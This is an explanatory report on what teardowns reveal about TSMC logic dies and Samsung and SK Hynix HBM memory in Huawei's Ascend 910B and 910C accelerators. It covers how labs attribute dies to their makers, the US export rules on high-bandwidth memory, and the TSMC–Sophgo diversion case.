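# What teardowns show about foreign-made memory in Huawei's Ascend AI chips

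## The parts of an Ascend accelerator and the export rules that apply to them

Ascend is a family of accelerators, or processors built for AI calculations, that the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company Huawei designs through its subsidiary HiSilicon and sells on cards or in servers. Chinese firms such as Baidu and Tencent have bought them as an alternative to the Nvidia chips that US export rules keep out of China. The US has also restricted Huawei's own purchases since 2019, but research firms that took apart two Ascend models, the 910B and the 910C, found silicon from TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker. They also found memory from Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea in the 910C.

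Whether anyone broke a rule in supplying those parts depends on what each part is, who bought it and when.

### Dies, stacks and packages

A chip factory prints many copies of a circuit on a round silicon wafer, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. The logic die does the computing. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the logic die on the first Ascend 910 measured 31.25 by 14.6 millimetres, and about 120 of them fit on a standard wafer.

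The memory is on separate dies from the logic. A computer's working memory is usually DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which in an ordinary machine sits on chips some distance from the processor and connects to it through fairly narrow channels. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) arranges DRAM differently, as AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) explains. The manufacturer piles several DRAM dies into a stack and connects the layers with tiny vertical links. A base die at the bottom handles traffic between the stack and the processor. The stack sits right next to the logic die on an interposer, a sheet of silicon that carries the wiring between them, and the short distance allows many more parallel channels. Buyers and analysts count HBM in stacks. The finished component, with logic and memory together, is called the package.

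HBM and logic dies are made on separate production lines and joined only during packaging. A single Ascend can therefore contain a logic die from one country and memory from another, bought years apart through different companies. Evidence of how Huawei obtained the logic die doesn't show how it obtained the memory, or vice versa.

AI accelerators need fast memory because their processors can calculate faster than memory can supply data. The fastest 910B is rated at 400 trillion operations a second, and its memory delivers 1,600 gigabytes a second, so it must perform about 250 operations on every byte it fetches or its cores sit idle. Much AI work involves fewer operations per byte. A language model that uses all its parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) has to read all of them from memory every time. If the parameters fill the 910B's 64 gigabytes, each reading takes 40 milliseconds,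 which limits output for a single user to about 25 tokens a second, however fast the logic die is. Operators can partly compensate by serving many users with each reading, but slow memory still leaves an expensive processor idle.

HBM also makes up half or more of the total cost of an AI chip, and about half for Nvidia's H100, according to the Washington-based analyst Ray Wang in *Export Controls and HBM*. Very few companies can make it. The South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung and the American firm Micron account for 97 percent of HBM wafer production, according to AI Frontiers. In early 2026 the leading Chinese memory maker, CXMT, was producing HBM2, a generation that the Korean firms first released in 2016. The generations that followed were HBM2E, HBM3 and HBM3E, each faster than the last. A Chinese designer who wanted HBM2E for an accelerator in these years had, in practice, three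 possible manufacturers, all foreign.

### The 910, 910B and 910C

The figures for the first two accelerators below come from CSET, which reviewed Huawei's technical documentation and the specifications of more than 20 servers. The stack count for the 910C comes from AI Frontiers.

| Accelerator | Year | Logic dies | HBM stacks | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910 | 2019 | 1 | 4 (HBM2) | up to 32 GB | 1,228 GB/s |
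| Ascend 910B | 2022 | 1 | 4 (HBM2E); 2 on the 910B4 model | 64 GB; 32 GB on the 910B4 | 1,600 GB/s; 800 GB/s on the 910B4 |
| Ascend 910C | 2024–25 | 2 | 8 (HBM2E) | about 128 GB | about 3,200 GB/s |

The memory capacity and bandwidth given for the 910C are the 910B's figures per stack, 16 gigabytes and 400 gigabytes a second, multiplied by the 910C's eight stacks. The table leaves out a small input-output die on the original 910, which did no AI computing and was made with an older manufacturing process.

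Huawei's first generation of Ascend 910 chips included models named "910 B" and "910 B Pro", which are easily confused with the later 910B series but unrelated to it. TSMC made the 910's logic die until US rules stopped it in 2020. CSET believed that SMIC, China's most advanced contract chipmaker, made the 910B's logic die, but the dismantled samples contained TSMC dies, which complicates that view.

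Estimates of how many accelerators Huawei could build depend on the number of memory stacks in each one. CSET used the 910B's bandwidth and capacity to infer that it has four. The industry standard for HBM2E allows at most 410 gigabytes a second per stack, so three stacks could not reach the chip's 1,600 gigabytes a second, while four stacks at 400 reach it exactly. Four stacks of 16 gigabytes also give the stated capacity of 64 gigabytes. The exception is the 910B4, whose 32 gigabytes and 800 gigabytes a second point to two stacks. Dividing a supply of stacks by four would therefore underestimate the number of 910Bs if many of them were 910B4s.

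Eight stacks for the 910C is consistent with a design that puts two 910B-class logic dies in one package, each with four stacks. CSET found that the documentation for the top 910C model first listed 50 computing cores and later only 24, and concluded that Huawei had cut the 910C back to the level of the 910B, which would suggest four stacks. But the 910C that Huawei later shipped has two logic dies, so eight is the better number. The choice matters because a million stacks would equip 125,000 910Cs at eight stacks each, compared with 250,000 ordinary 910Bs at four.

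### How US rules reach memory made in Korea

US law can apply to a stack that Samsung makes in South Korea and sells to a company in Shenzhen, even though the stack never passes through the United States. Under the foreign direct product rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. The rules apply to the two Korean memory makers because, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains, both companies make all their chips with American equipment.

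Each of these rules applies only to a particular combination of goods, destinations, buyers or uses. One Chinese company could therefore be allowed to buy an HBM2E stack while another was barred from buying the same product. The combinations have changed twice in ways that matter for Huawei.

**Until mid-September 2020**, Samsung and SK Hynix could sell to Huawei directly. The US Commerce Department had put Huawei on the Entity List, its list of organisations to which exports need a licence, in May 2019. (CSET dates the listing to 2020, the year of the next restriction.) But the listing at first applied mainly to goods from the United States and to foreign goods with a substantial share of American content, in most cases more than 25 percent by value. A chip made in a Korean factory did not need a licence just because the factory used American machines.

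The government closed that route in two steps in 2020. In May it extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei designed and had others manufacture, a change aimed at TSMC. In August it extended the rule to chips designed by anyone, including standard parts such as memory, if Huawei was a party to the sale or the seller knew the chips would go into Huawei's products. Accounts of the Korean memory trade usually put the cut-off in mid-September, when the transition period ended.

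From then until the end of 2024, selling HBM to Huawei required a US licence, but selling it to other companies in China generally did not. The packages of chip controls that Washington issued in October 2022 and October 2023 covered AI processors and chipmaking equipment, and CSIS notes that neither restricted HBM for China as a whole. There were some limits on particular users and uses, but CSIS did not consider them strategically significant, and Chinese firms kept buying HBM in very large volumes.

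Whether a sale in this period broke the Huawei rule depended largely on what the seller knew. Under US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a company cannot protect itself by deliberately avoiding the facts. A manufacturer that sold stacks to a Chinese distributor in good faith had not broken the rule if the distributor then passed them on to Huawei. But the licence requirement also covers transfers within China, so a company that knowingly passed the stacks to Huawei needed a licence even if the original sale had been legal.

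This makes the common phrase "before the restrictions" ambiguous. Wang, for instance, writes that Huawei's Ascends use Korean HBM2 and HBM2E "sourced before the restrictions took effect". That may well be true of the December 2024 restrictions, but it would not make the purchases lawful, because Huawei had by then been under its own restriction for more than four years.

The current rules, in force since 31 December 2024, come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which created a new entry for HBM, 3A090.c, on the list of controlled goods. The Bureau's stated reason was that China's own advanced AI chips "rely upon imported HBM". *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), a guide by the law firm Covington, confirms that the foreign direct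 product rule for advanced computing brings stacks made outside the United States under this entry.

The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but exporters did not have to comply with its HBM provisions until 31 December. Until then, they could still sell HBM to ordinary Chinese customers without the new licence, and Chinese companies reportedly used the time to stock up. The delay did not make it legal to sell to Huawei.

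Since the deadline, any shipment of standalone HBM to China has needed a licence or an exception. The Bureau presumes approval for recipients such as the Chinese plant of an American or Korean company, and denial for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The restriction also applies to Chinese companies abroad. In CSIS's example, Huawei could not avoid it by having a subsidiary in Vietnam place the order.

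### The bandwidth density test

The 2024 rule does not list HBM generations by name. It sets a number. Memory falls under the new entry if its "memory bandwidth density" is above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, and the formula is:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack (GB/s) ÷ area of the stack (mm²)

The Bureau based the control on bandwidth density rather than bandwidth so that chip designers could not avoid it by using more, smaller stacks.

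Published descriptions disagree about which generations of memory the export rule covers. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, says it covers memory more advanced than HBM2E, while Bloomberg says it covers HBM2 and later generations. The 910C samples contained HBM2E, which the rule would cover under Bloomberg's description but not under SemiAnalysis's.

The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* has the figures to settle it. The fastest HBM2E stacks deliver 461 gigabytes a second. The site estimates the area of a stack at somewhere between 100 and 125 square millimetres. That gives:

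- 461 ÷ 100 = 4.6 GB/s per mm²
- 461 ÷ 125 = 3.7 GB/s per mm²

Both results are well above the threshold of 2. The areas are only estimates, but an HBM2E stack would have to cover more than 230 square millimetres, nearly twice the larger estimate, to fall below it. Older HBM2, at 307 gigabytes a second, comes to between 2.5 and 3.1, which is also above the threshold. The Bureau wrote in the rule that all HBM stacks then in production exceeded it. So Bloomberg's description is the correct one, and HBM2E has needed a licence for China since the end of 2024.

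Memory above 2 needs a licence under the rule, but memory between 2 and 3.3 may be exempt if the sale meets strict conditions. Some of the confusion probably comes from the second number. The Next Platform took 3.3 as the limit for exports to China and concluded that HBM2 would still get through, and CSIS repeated the figure as the point where country-wide controls begin. US officials told CSIS that they did intend to let HBM2 through under this exemption, so both publications were right about the practical result for HBM2, even though they misplaced the threshold.

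The estimates of area start to matter at the 3.3 threshold. HBM2E running at 410 gigabytes a second, the maximum in the industry standard, has a bandwidth density of 4.1 gigabytes a second per square millimetre on a stack of 100 square millimetres and 3.28 on one of 125. A slower and larger HBM2E stack might just qualify for the exemption on density alone.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* would not help Huawei, because it excludes buyers whom other rules already bar from receiving the memory, and the Entity List bars Huawei. It also excludes any finished chip powerful enough to count as a controlled AI processor. To qualify, the designer of the finished chip must buy the memory directly, and the seller must ship it straight to the packaging plant. Sales to distributors do not qualify. If a Chinese company owns the plant, the plant must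 send the finished chips back to the exporter, who compares the number of memory stacks in them with the number shipped. If the two differ by more than 1 percent, further shipments stop until someone explains the difference, and the exporter must report it to the Bureau if nobody can explain it.

### Memory that is already joined to a processor

Entry 3A090.c no longer applies once a memory stack is packaged with a logic die, if the package's main function is processing. Whether the package needs a licence then depends on the processor's performance.

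The main measure is "total processing performance", the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. The fastest 910B performs 400 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 6,400. A data-centre chip is controlled if it scores at least 4,800, or at a lower score if its performance is high for its area. A processor of the 910B's class is therefore controlled regardless of its memory.

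The Bureau reasoned that controls on the finished product were enough to cover the memory inside it. HBM attached to a die that serves only as its control interface still counts as HBM, so a seller cannot pass off a stack as a processor because it has a base die. But a package with a real but weak processor can fall below every processing threshold while carrying stacks that would need a licence if sold alone. AI Frontiers reports that several Taiwanese companies used this gap to get Samsung HBM into China.

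Later rules have not changed this arrangement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reissued the entry two months later with the same threshold of 2 and the same exclusion for memory packaged with a processor. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) added memory to the licensing policy for finished AI chips bound for China. The policy now has one test for processing performance (21,000) and another for total DRAM bandwidth (6,500 gigabytes a second), which is measured for the whole chip rather than for each stack. The most recent change, the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November and restricts overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. A law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim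 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists HBM as an exception to that control, so standalone stacks remain under their own entry from 2024.

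## How a teardown identifies who made a chip

To determine whether a part reached Huawei legally, investigators first need to know who made it. For the Ascend chips, most of that identification comes from TechInsights, an Ottawa company that takes electronic products apart and sells its findings. A lab examines a product from the outside in, and prefers to have several samples because much of the work destroys them.

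### From the product to the bare silicon

A lab must first get hold of the product. This is easy enough for consumer goods. Dan Hutcheson, TechInsights' vice chair, says in *Huawei Strikes Back* that a Huawei Mate 60 Pro phone reached Ottawa less than a week after it went on sale in China. For data-centre chips, the lab has to buy a card or a whole server. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* gives the model number of the Supermicro server its sample came from. For the Ascend 910B, the firm bought an Atlas 300T A2 accelerator card, according to heise online's *Surprise*.

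The lab's findings apply to the card it bought, and another card sold under the same name may contain different parts. Chinese samples may also have become harder to get. In October 2025 China barred TechInsights from doing business with any organisation or individual in the country, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025).

Analysts X-ray a package early in a teardown because X-rays leave it intact. The images show how many dies the package holds and how those dies are arranged. In *The State-of-the-Art in IC Reverse Engineering*, Torrance and James describe an iPod nano in which X-ray and optical inspection showed that each 64-gigabit memory part was two stacked packages, each containing four 8-gigabit dies. An X-ray of an accelerator shows the number of logic dies and memory stacks, but it seldom identifies who made them.

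The lab then opens the package. Acid dissolves plastic packaging without damaging the die. If several dies sit under one metal lid, the lab can mill the lid off, according to *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering.

Once the dies are exposed, the engineers can measure them and read the tiny marks on their surface, which often include a part number and the initials of the company that designed the die. The factory forms these marks in the same layers as the circuit, so they are hard to alter. Marks on the outside of the package are weaker evidence because someone can sand them off and print new ones, and even genuine ones can be uninformative. Wccftech reported that the package of Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor carried markings similar to those of two earlier Kirins, although its die was 15 percent larger than its immediate predecessor's.

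To learn how the factory built the chip, the lab cuts one sample straight down through all its layers, destroying it. A scanning electron microscope images the cut face with a beam of electrons, showing how thick each layer is. A transmission electron microscope shows finer detail by sending the beam through a very thin slice. The beam also makes each element give off X-rays at its own energies, which the lab uses to identify the materials. In one Texas Instruments phone chip, Torrance and James found copper, aluminium, titanium nitride and tantalum nitride in the wiring, and insulating layers as thin as 47 nanometres.

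Knowing the layer thicknesses, a technician can strip another sample one layer at a time with acid, plasma or polishing, and photograph each layer from above. The technician has to keep the surface flat and stop before damaging the layer below. Each microscope image covers only a small area at the magnification needed, so software stitches together thousands of images per layer. Reconstructing a whole circuit requires all of this work, but a few cross-sections and close views of selected regions are often enough to identify the manufacturer. After about 24 hours of analysis, TechInsights announced that SMIC had made the Mate 60 Pro's processor.

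### Matching a logic die to a foundry

The marks on a logic die usually identify the designer's product but not the foundry, the contract chipmaker (such as TSMC or SMIC) that made it. For example, the processor in TechInsights' *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis* has the HiSilicon part number Hi1980, though TSMC made it.

To identify the manufacturer, the lab looks at features the designer doesn't control. A foundry gives its customers a manufacturing process with fixed rules, including how closely they may place transistors and wires. The designer decides what the circuit does and where its blocks go, but the foundry's rules determine the spacing within the blocks.

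Engineers describe this spacing by its pitch, the distance from one feature to the next one like it. In a modern transistor, current runs through thin upright ridges of silicon called fins, and a gate lying across the fins switches it on and off. Fins and gates each have a pitch, as does each layer of wiring above them, numbered upwards from M0. Designers assemble logic from small standard cells, all of the same height. That height is also characteristic of the process, as is the area of a cell of SRAM, the fast memory built into the logic die.

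Full sets of these measurements are rarely free to read. One exception is *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), from the teardown lab that SemiAnalysis runs in Oregon. It compares a Huawei Kirin 9030, made on SMIC's N+3 process, with a MediaTek phone chip made on TSMC's N6. It also gives the percentage changes from SMIC's previous process, N+2, so readers can calculate most of N+2's dimensions.

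| Feature | TSMC N6 | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 63 nm | 57 nm |
| Standard cell height | 240 nm | 252 nm | 228 nm |
| M0 wiring pitch | about 40 nm | about 40 nm | 32.5 nm |
| M1 wiring pitch | 57 nm | 42 nm | 38 nm |
| M1 lines for every two gates | 2 | 3 | 3 |

N6 refines TSMC's older N7 process without directly shrinking its pitches. Comparing the first two columns is therefore close to what a lab does when it works out whether a 7-nanometre-class Huawei chip was made on TSMC's N7 or SMIC's N+2.

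No single measurement is enough to identify a chip's maker. TSMC's N6 and SMIC's N+3 have the same gate pitch, their transistor densities differ by only about 5 percent, and the estimated area of N+3's densest SRAM cell is only slightly below that of TSMC's. The ratio of M1 lines to gates clearly distinguishes the two processes, but it could mislead in another case, because TSMC's N7+, which it used for the original Ascend 910, has three M1 lines for every two gates, as N+3 does. The position of the gate's electrical contact also helps, since N+3 places it directly above the working part of the transistor, while N6 places it to one side.

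TechInsights took the same approach with the Kirin 9000s in the Mate 60 Pro. It attributed the chip to SMIC from "various identifying features on the die", which it did not list publicly, and used the gate, fin and wiring pitches to class the process as 7-nanometre. Die area would not have identified the manufacturer, because the chip measured 107 square millimetres and the earlier Kirin 9000, made by TSMC, measured 105. When the Kirin 9020 appeared, TechInsights matched it to the same SMIC process because the 9020 and the 9000s had the same smallest features, wiring layers and critical dimensions. Once a chip has been securely attributed, later chips can be compared with it, but any mistake in the first attribution would carry over to them.

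Measurement error can mislead a teardown. The STEEL Team and colleagues warn that their smallest measurements come from a handful of cuts and are approximate. They measured one N6 wiring layer at about 43 nanometres where they expected about 40, and attributed the difference to sparse wiring at that spot. Another of their cuts, aimed at graphics logic in the Kirin, appeared to show a strange new cell design, but chemical analysis showed that they had cut into the adjacent SRAM.

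Imitation is a more serious worry for the Ascends. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* says N+2 is reportedly a close copy of TSMC's N7. When TechInsights attributed the 910B's logic die to TSMC, heise online listed an even more exact copy by SMIC as one possible explanation. The dimensions in the table are evidence against that explanation. N+2's gate pitch is about 10 percent larger than TSMC's, and its M1 layer follows a different pattern, so a SMIC die that matched N7 throughout would need a different process from the one used for Huawei's phone chips.

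A lab that has measured the whole set and has reference chips from both foundries can be very confident about which foundry made a die. It can be less sure which variant of its process the foundry used, since some variants share their main dimensions.

### Matching HBM to its maker

HBM is easier to attribute because the three main suppliers design and make their own DRAM dies and mark them with their own part numbers. TechInsights also has reference dies for comparison. Its *SK Hynix H5WE16ECM 16Gb D1y HBM2E Die Memory Floorplan Analysis* documents a die from an Nvidia A100, and its *Samsung K4C6E1K6MB 3rd Gen. 16Gb HBM2E DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* documents one from an Intel server processor. Both dies are HBM2E, like the memory in the 910C samples.

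If a mark is missing or illegible, the die's layout can still identify the maker. Most of a DRAM die consists of repeated blocks of memory cells with control circuits between them, and each company arranges these in its own way. Cell size and the spacing of the wires that select the cells also depend on the maker's process. Anyone who put a false mark on a die would also have to reproduce these features to make the mark consistent with the other evidence.

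Marks on the DRAM dies identify who made them, but not necessarily who stacked them. To identify who stacked them, the lab can examine the base die and the vertical links between the layers. These links are through-silicon vias (metal-filled holes through each die), joined from one die to the next by tiny solder bumps. The spacing and density of the links vary between products, as does the material that fills the gaps around the bumps.

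That filler is especially useful for identifying who made an HBM2E stack, because SK Hynix changed its assembly method with that generation. It melts the bumps of the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with a liquid epoxy compound. It previously used the industry's standard method, which places a film between the dies and bonds them with heat and pressure. Samsung and Micron still use film, according to TrendForce. A cross-section of an SK Hynix HBM2E stack should therefore contain moulded epoxy where a Samsung one contains film. If the base die, the filler and the DRAM all point to one company, it is very unlikely that another company assembled the stack from its dies.

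TechInsights has published short notes on two Nvidia accelerators whose memory suppliers nobody disputes. In its note on the B200, TechInsights (2025) identified the memory as SK Hynix HBM3E, in eight stacks, each with eight memory dies above a separate controller die. Only subscribers can see the detailed evidence.

TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes the method in more detail. Engineers took a Micron HBM3E stack from the accelerator and examined it with X-rays, cross-sections, electron microscopy and delayering. They found twelve 24-gigabit DRAM dies on a base die, for a total of 288 gigabits, or 36 gigabytes, which matches the product's specified capacity. They identified the DRAM process as Micron's 1β generation and recorded the density of the vertical connections, the bonding materials, the chemistry of the filler and how Micron had cut the dies apart.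 TechInsights had never analysed Micron HBM before, so it presumably relied more on marks and its knowledge of Micron's ordinary DRAM than on comparison with earlier stacks.

Both examples show that the procedure works on a modern accelerator with its memory sealed inside the package. Neither was a blind test, since the engineers could have known the likely supplier in advance, and two correct identifications are too few to estimate an error rate.

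When a legible die mark and the die's layout point to the same memory maker, the identification is about as secure as a teardown can make it. Generalising from it to other memory is riskier. The STEEL lab found Samsung memory in some units of one Huawei phone model and memory from the Chinese maker CXMT in others. Similarly, opening one stack on a 910C does not prove who made the other seven, though X-rays and marks can show whether they look alike. Tearing down a few 910Cs also cannot establish each supplier's share across all 910Cs.

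### Why the maker is easier to prove than the route

A die's marks and dimensions don't change after it is made, so they can't show who later bought or sold it. A Samsung memory stack looks the same whether Samsung sold it to Huawei in early 2020 or an intermediary bought it years later and passed it on. The same teardown finding can therefore fit several sales histories, some legal and some not.

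A teardown can identify who made a chip without showing how Huawei got it. For the TSMC die in the 910B, heise online listed two explanations besides imitation by SMIC: Huawei had stored chips since 2020, or TSMC was still making them for Huawei, directly or through other companies. Both are consistent with a correct attribution to TSMC. A date of manufacture can rule out some routes, but choosing among the rest takes order records, shipping documents or testimony. Another lab can buy a second card and check the maker, while evidence about the route may exist only in the files of companies with reasons not to release it.

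### Who pays for teardowns and who can check them

Ottawa Business Journal's *Intelligent move* traces TechInsights to the 1980s, when the Ottawa firm MOSAID began dissecting memory chips. MOSAID spun the business off in 1989. In 2016 it merged with its Ottawa rival Chipworks, where Torrance and James worked. The private equity firm Oakley Capital, a part owner, called TechInsights "a highly successful subscription business" in an announcement of new investment (CVC, 2021). According to the STEEL lab, a competitor, TechInsights' owners were selling it by June 2026.

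According to SemiWiki, customers for teardowns include chipmakers, patent licensors, investors and government agencies. Torrance and James say the demand comes from companies that want to know how a competitor's product works and lawyers who want evidence that someone has used a patent. US law on chip designs expressly allows people to take chips apart for analysis.

TechInsights has good reason to be accurate, because some of its clients make the chips it describes and would notice a mistake. It also gains publicity from a striking result about Huawei and has a commercial reason to keep the proof behind a subscription. The 910C findings reached the public through a press statement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Outsiders cannot use that statement to read the die marks or compare the measured pitches with those of a reference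 chip. Similarly, Clarke noted in *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights* that the freely available documents on SMIC's earlier N+1 process did not mention M1, the layer that best distinguishes SMIC's later processes from TSMC's N6.

Academic researchers can't easily fill the gap, because the equipment costs millions of dollars and the law on sharing images of other companies' chips is unsettled. When Karadağ and colleagues tested all 30 sets of tools and data that researchers in their field had released, they could reproduce the main results with only seven.

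The best outside check on a teardown is a second lab's analysis. Yole Group sells physical analyses of HBM, and SemiAnalysis says its Oregon lab, STEEL, will regularly release free teardowns of consumer chips. STEEL and the Ottawa lab TechInsights have already examined the same Huawei processor, the Kirin 9030 Pro. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* attributes it to SMIC's N+3 process, as does STEEL, which published many of its measurements. The manufacturers could check most directly, because they hold the original designs and can compare them with the marks and layout of a disputed die.

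## Teardown findings on the logic dies

TechInsights found a TSMC die in an Ascend 910B in October 2024, and TSMC matched it to orders from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. A year later, TechInsights reported TSMC dies in the 910C as well. Before the 910B teardown, observers usually assumed that SMIC made the chip in China.

### Why analysts expected a SMIC die

Nobody disputes that TSMC made the logic die for the original Ascend 910. It did so from 2019 until September 2020 on N7+, a 7-nanometre-class process that uses extreme ultraviolet light to print a few of the chip's layers. When US rules ended that arrangement, SMIC, which later made the Mate 60 Pro's 7-nanometre processor, was the obvious replacement. The assumption that SMIC had taken over persisted after the teardown. In May 2025, ITIF's *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* still described Huawei as having moved production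 to mainland China and as making the 910B by 2022.

Photographs of the bare dies seemed to support this view. *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, a Tom's Hardware article, reported on a set posted under the name Kurnalsalts.

| | Ascend 910 | Ascend 910B |
|---|---|---|
| Logic die dimensions | 14.6 × 31.25 mm | 21.32 × 31.22 mm |
| Logic die area | 456 mm² | 666 mm² |
| AI cores | 32 | 25 |

The 910B die is almost exactly as long as the 910's and 46 percent wider, yet it has seven fewer cores. Total die area per core is about 14 square millimetres on the 910 and nearly 27 on the 910B. Tom's Hardware reasoned that either SMIC's process packed transistors less densely than TSMC's or Huawei had made each core much larger. It thought the second unlikely, so the size difference looked like a sign that SMIC had made the 910B die.

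But die area depends on the design as well as the factory. Comparing the density of two processes requires the same circuit on both dies, or at least a transistor count for each, but Kurnalsalts believed the 910B's cores were a new type. The research group Epoch AI gives about 665 square millimetres for each logic die in the 910C, and many of those dies reportedly came from TSMC. So the explanation Tom's Hardware dismissed, a bigger core, is probably closer to the truth.

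The photographs show that the 910B has a new logic die. Its size and cores differ from those of the 910's die, so it needed new masks, which carry the pattern for each layer of a chip. Huawei therefore could not have produced 910Bs by relabelling leftover 910s.

### The TSMC die in the 910B

TechInsights released its findings on the 910B on 9 October 2024, according to the Taipei Times (2024). BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* relied on unnamed people familiar with the teardown because the report was not public, and TechInsights declined to comment. Those people spoke of "at least one" dismantled accelerator, so the public evidence in October 2024 may have come from a single card.

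Huawei told Bloomberg that it had not "produced any chips via TSMC" since the US extended the foreign direct product rule against it in 2020. It added that it had "never launched the 910B chip", but the Chinese company iFlytek unveiled a server containing the 910B in August 2023, and Baidu ordered more than 1,000 units that year. Huawei's statement may be true in the narrow sense that it never held a launch event for the chip.

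TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. This does not rule out TSMC having sold dies to another company that passed them on to Huawei.

Old stock was a reasonable guess at the time. Huawei had bought large quantities of chips before the 2020 deadline, and at the end of 2023 it released a laptop with a TSMC-made processor. TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* dates the processor's packaging to week 35 of 2020, a few weeks before TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei, so Huawei had evidently kept some chips for three years before selling them.

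The other possibility was an intermediary, which some commentators found hard to believe. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* called it impossible for Huawei to slip such a complex design past TSMC under another company's name. More cautiously, heise online argued that TSMC always knows what it is producing, so it would have recognised the 910B as a relative of the 910 unless the chip had been extensively redesigned. Judging by the photographs, the 910B was extensively redesigned.

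### How TSMC traced the die to Sophgo

On 11 October, two days after TechInsights released its findings, TSMC discovered that chips it had made for a "specific customer" had ended up with Huawei, according to a Taiwanese official cited in Fortune's *TSMC cuts off customer secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024). TSMC stopped shipping to that customer around the middle of the month, according to The Edge Singapore's *TSMC cuts off client after discovering chips sent to Huawei*. On 23 October, TSMC said it had notified the US and Taiwanese governments.

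Reuters then named Sophgo as the customer, citing sources who said the company had ordered chips from TSMC identical to the one in the 910B, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts Shipments to Chinese Firm Sophgo* (2024).

TechInsights could not have learned from the silicon who bought the die in the 910B. TSMC has each customer's design and orders on file, so it could look up the buyer once it knew which die was used.

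TSMC's records cover the dies only until TSMC shipped them to its customer. When Reuters named Sophgo as that customer, it was still unclear how the chip had got from Sophgo into Huawei's product.

Sophgo denied any involvement. *Sophgo Responds to U.S. Chip Export Restrictions, Denies Business Ties with Huawei* (Sun, 2024) reports the company's statement that it had "never been engaged in any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei" and that the US investigation had nothing to do with its products. Neither claim explains the reported match. A company that orders chips from a foundry also supplies the design, so if Sophgo's order was identical to the die in a Huawei accelerator, Sophgo must have got the design from somewhere. It is hard to think of a source that would not lead back to Huawei, directly or indirectly. However, the reports of the match came from anonymous sources,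 and TSMC holds the documents that would prove it.

### US action against Sophgo and TSMC

The US Commerce Department nevertheless announced on 15 January 2025 that it was putting Sophgo on the Entity List. Freifeld (2025) noted in *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor* that the government generally denies licences to supply companies on the list. On the same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2025) announced stricter checks by foundries on their customers. The department had already ordered TSMC in November 2024 to stop shipping chips to China that could be used for AI and were made on 7-nanometre or more advanced processes.

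Sophgo was one of 16 companies in that batch, 14 of them in China and two in Singapore. According to a summary by the law firm Thompson Hine, the official grounds were that the companies had supported Chinese work on advanced chips with military and surveillance uses, supplied China's public security bodies, and posed "a risk of diversion to Huawei". These grounds cover the whole group, and "risk" is a weaker word than the press used about Sophgo. An Entity List decision is administrative, so the government did not have to prove its case in court. The listing still badly hurt Sophgo's business. By October 2025 its wafer orders at TSMC had fallen to zero, according to supply-chain sources cited in Chen (2025), in *Weekly news roundup*.

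Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), a Reuters story, reported that the Commerce Department was investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo. TSMC could be penalised even if it knew nothing about Huawei's involvement, because US rules also bar its Taiwanese factories from making certain advanced chips for any customer in China without a licence. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, told Reuters that the die was plainly designed for AI and that TSMC should not have made it for a company headquartered in China.

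The billion-dollar figure is a maximum. The regulations allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, which implies sales of more than about $500 million. Actual penalties can be much lower. In 2023 the hard-disk maker Seagate settled for $300 million, about 27 percent of the value of the more than $1.1 billion of drives it had shipped to Huawei. The same proportion of $500 million would be around $136 million.

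No penalty against TSMC appears to have become public, though some accounts have treated the fine as settled. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) wrote in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion". Eight days earlier, Reuters had reported only that a fine was possible. The Commerce Department usually starts such a case with a proposed charging letter, which gives the company 30 days to respond, and in April 2025 it had taken no public action against TSMC. TSMC said it was cooperating.

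### The estimate of 2.9 million dies

The most widely used figure for the number of dies Huawei obtained through Sophgo is SemiAnalysis's 2.9 million. Heim estimates nearly 3 million. Government officials told the think tank CSIS that the number was more than 2 million, according to a passage quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. The officials' number is a minimum, so it is consistent with the other two.

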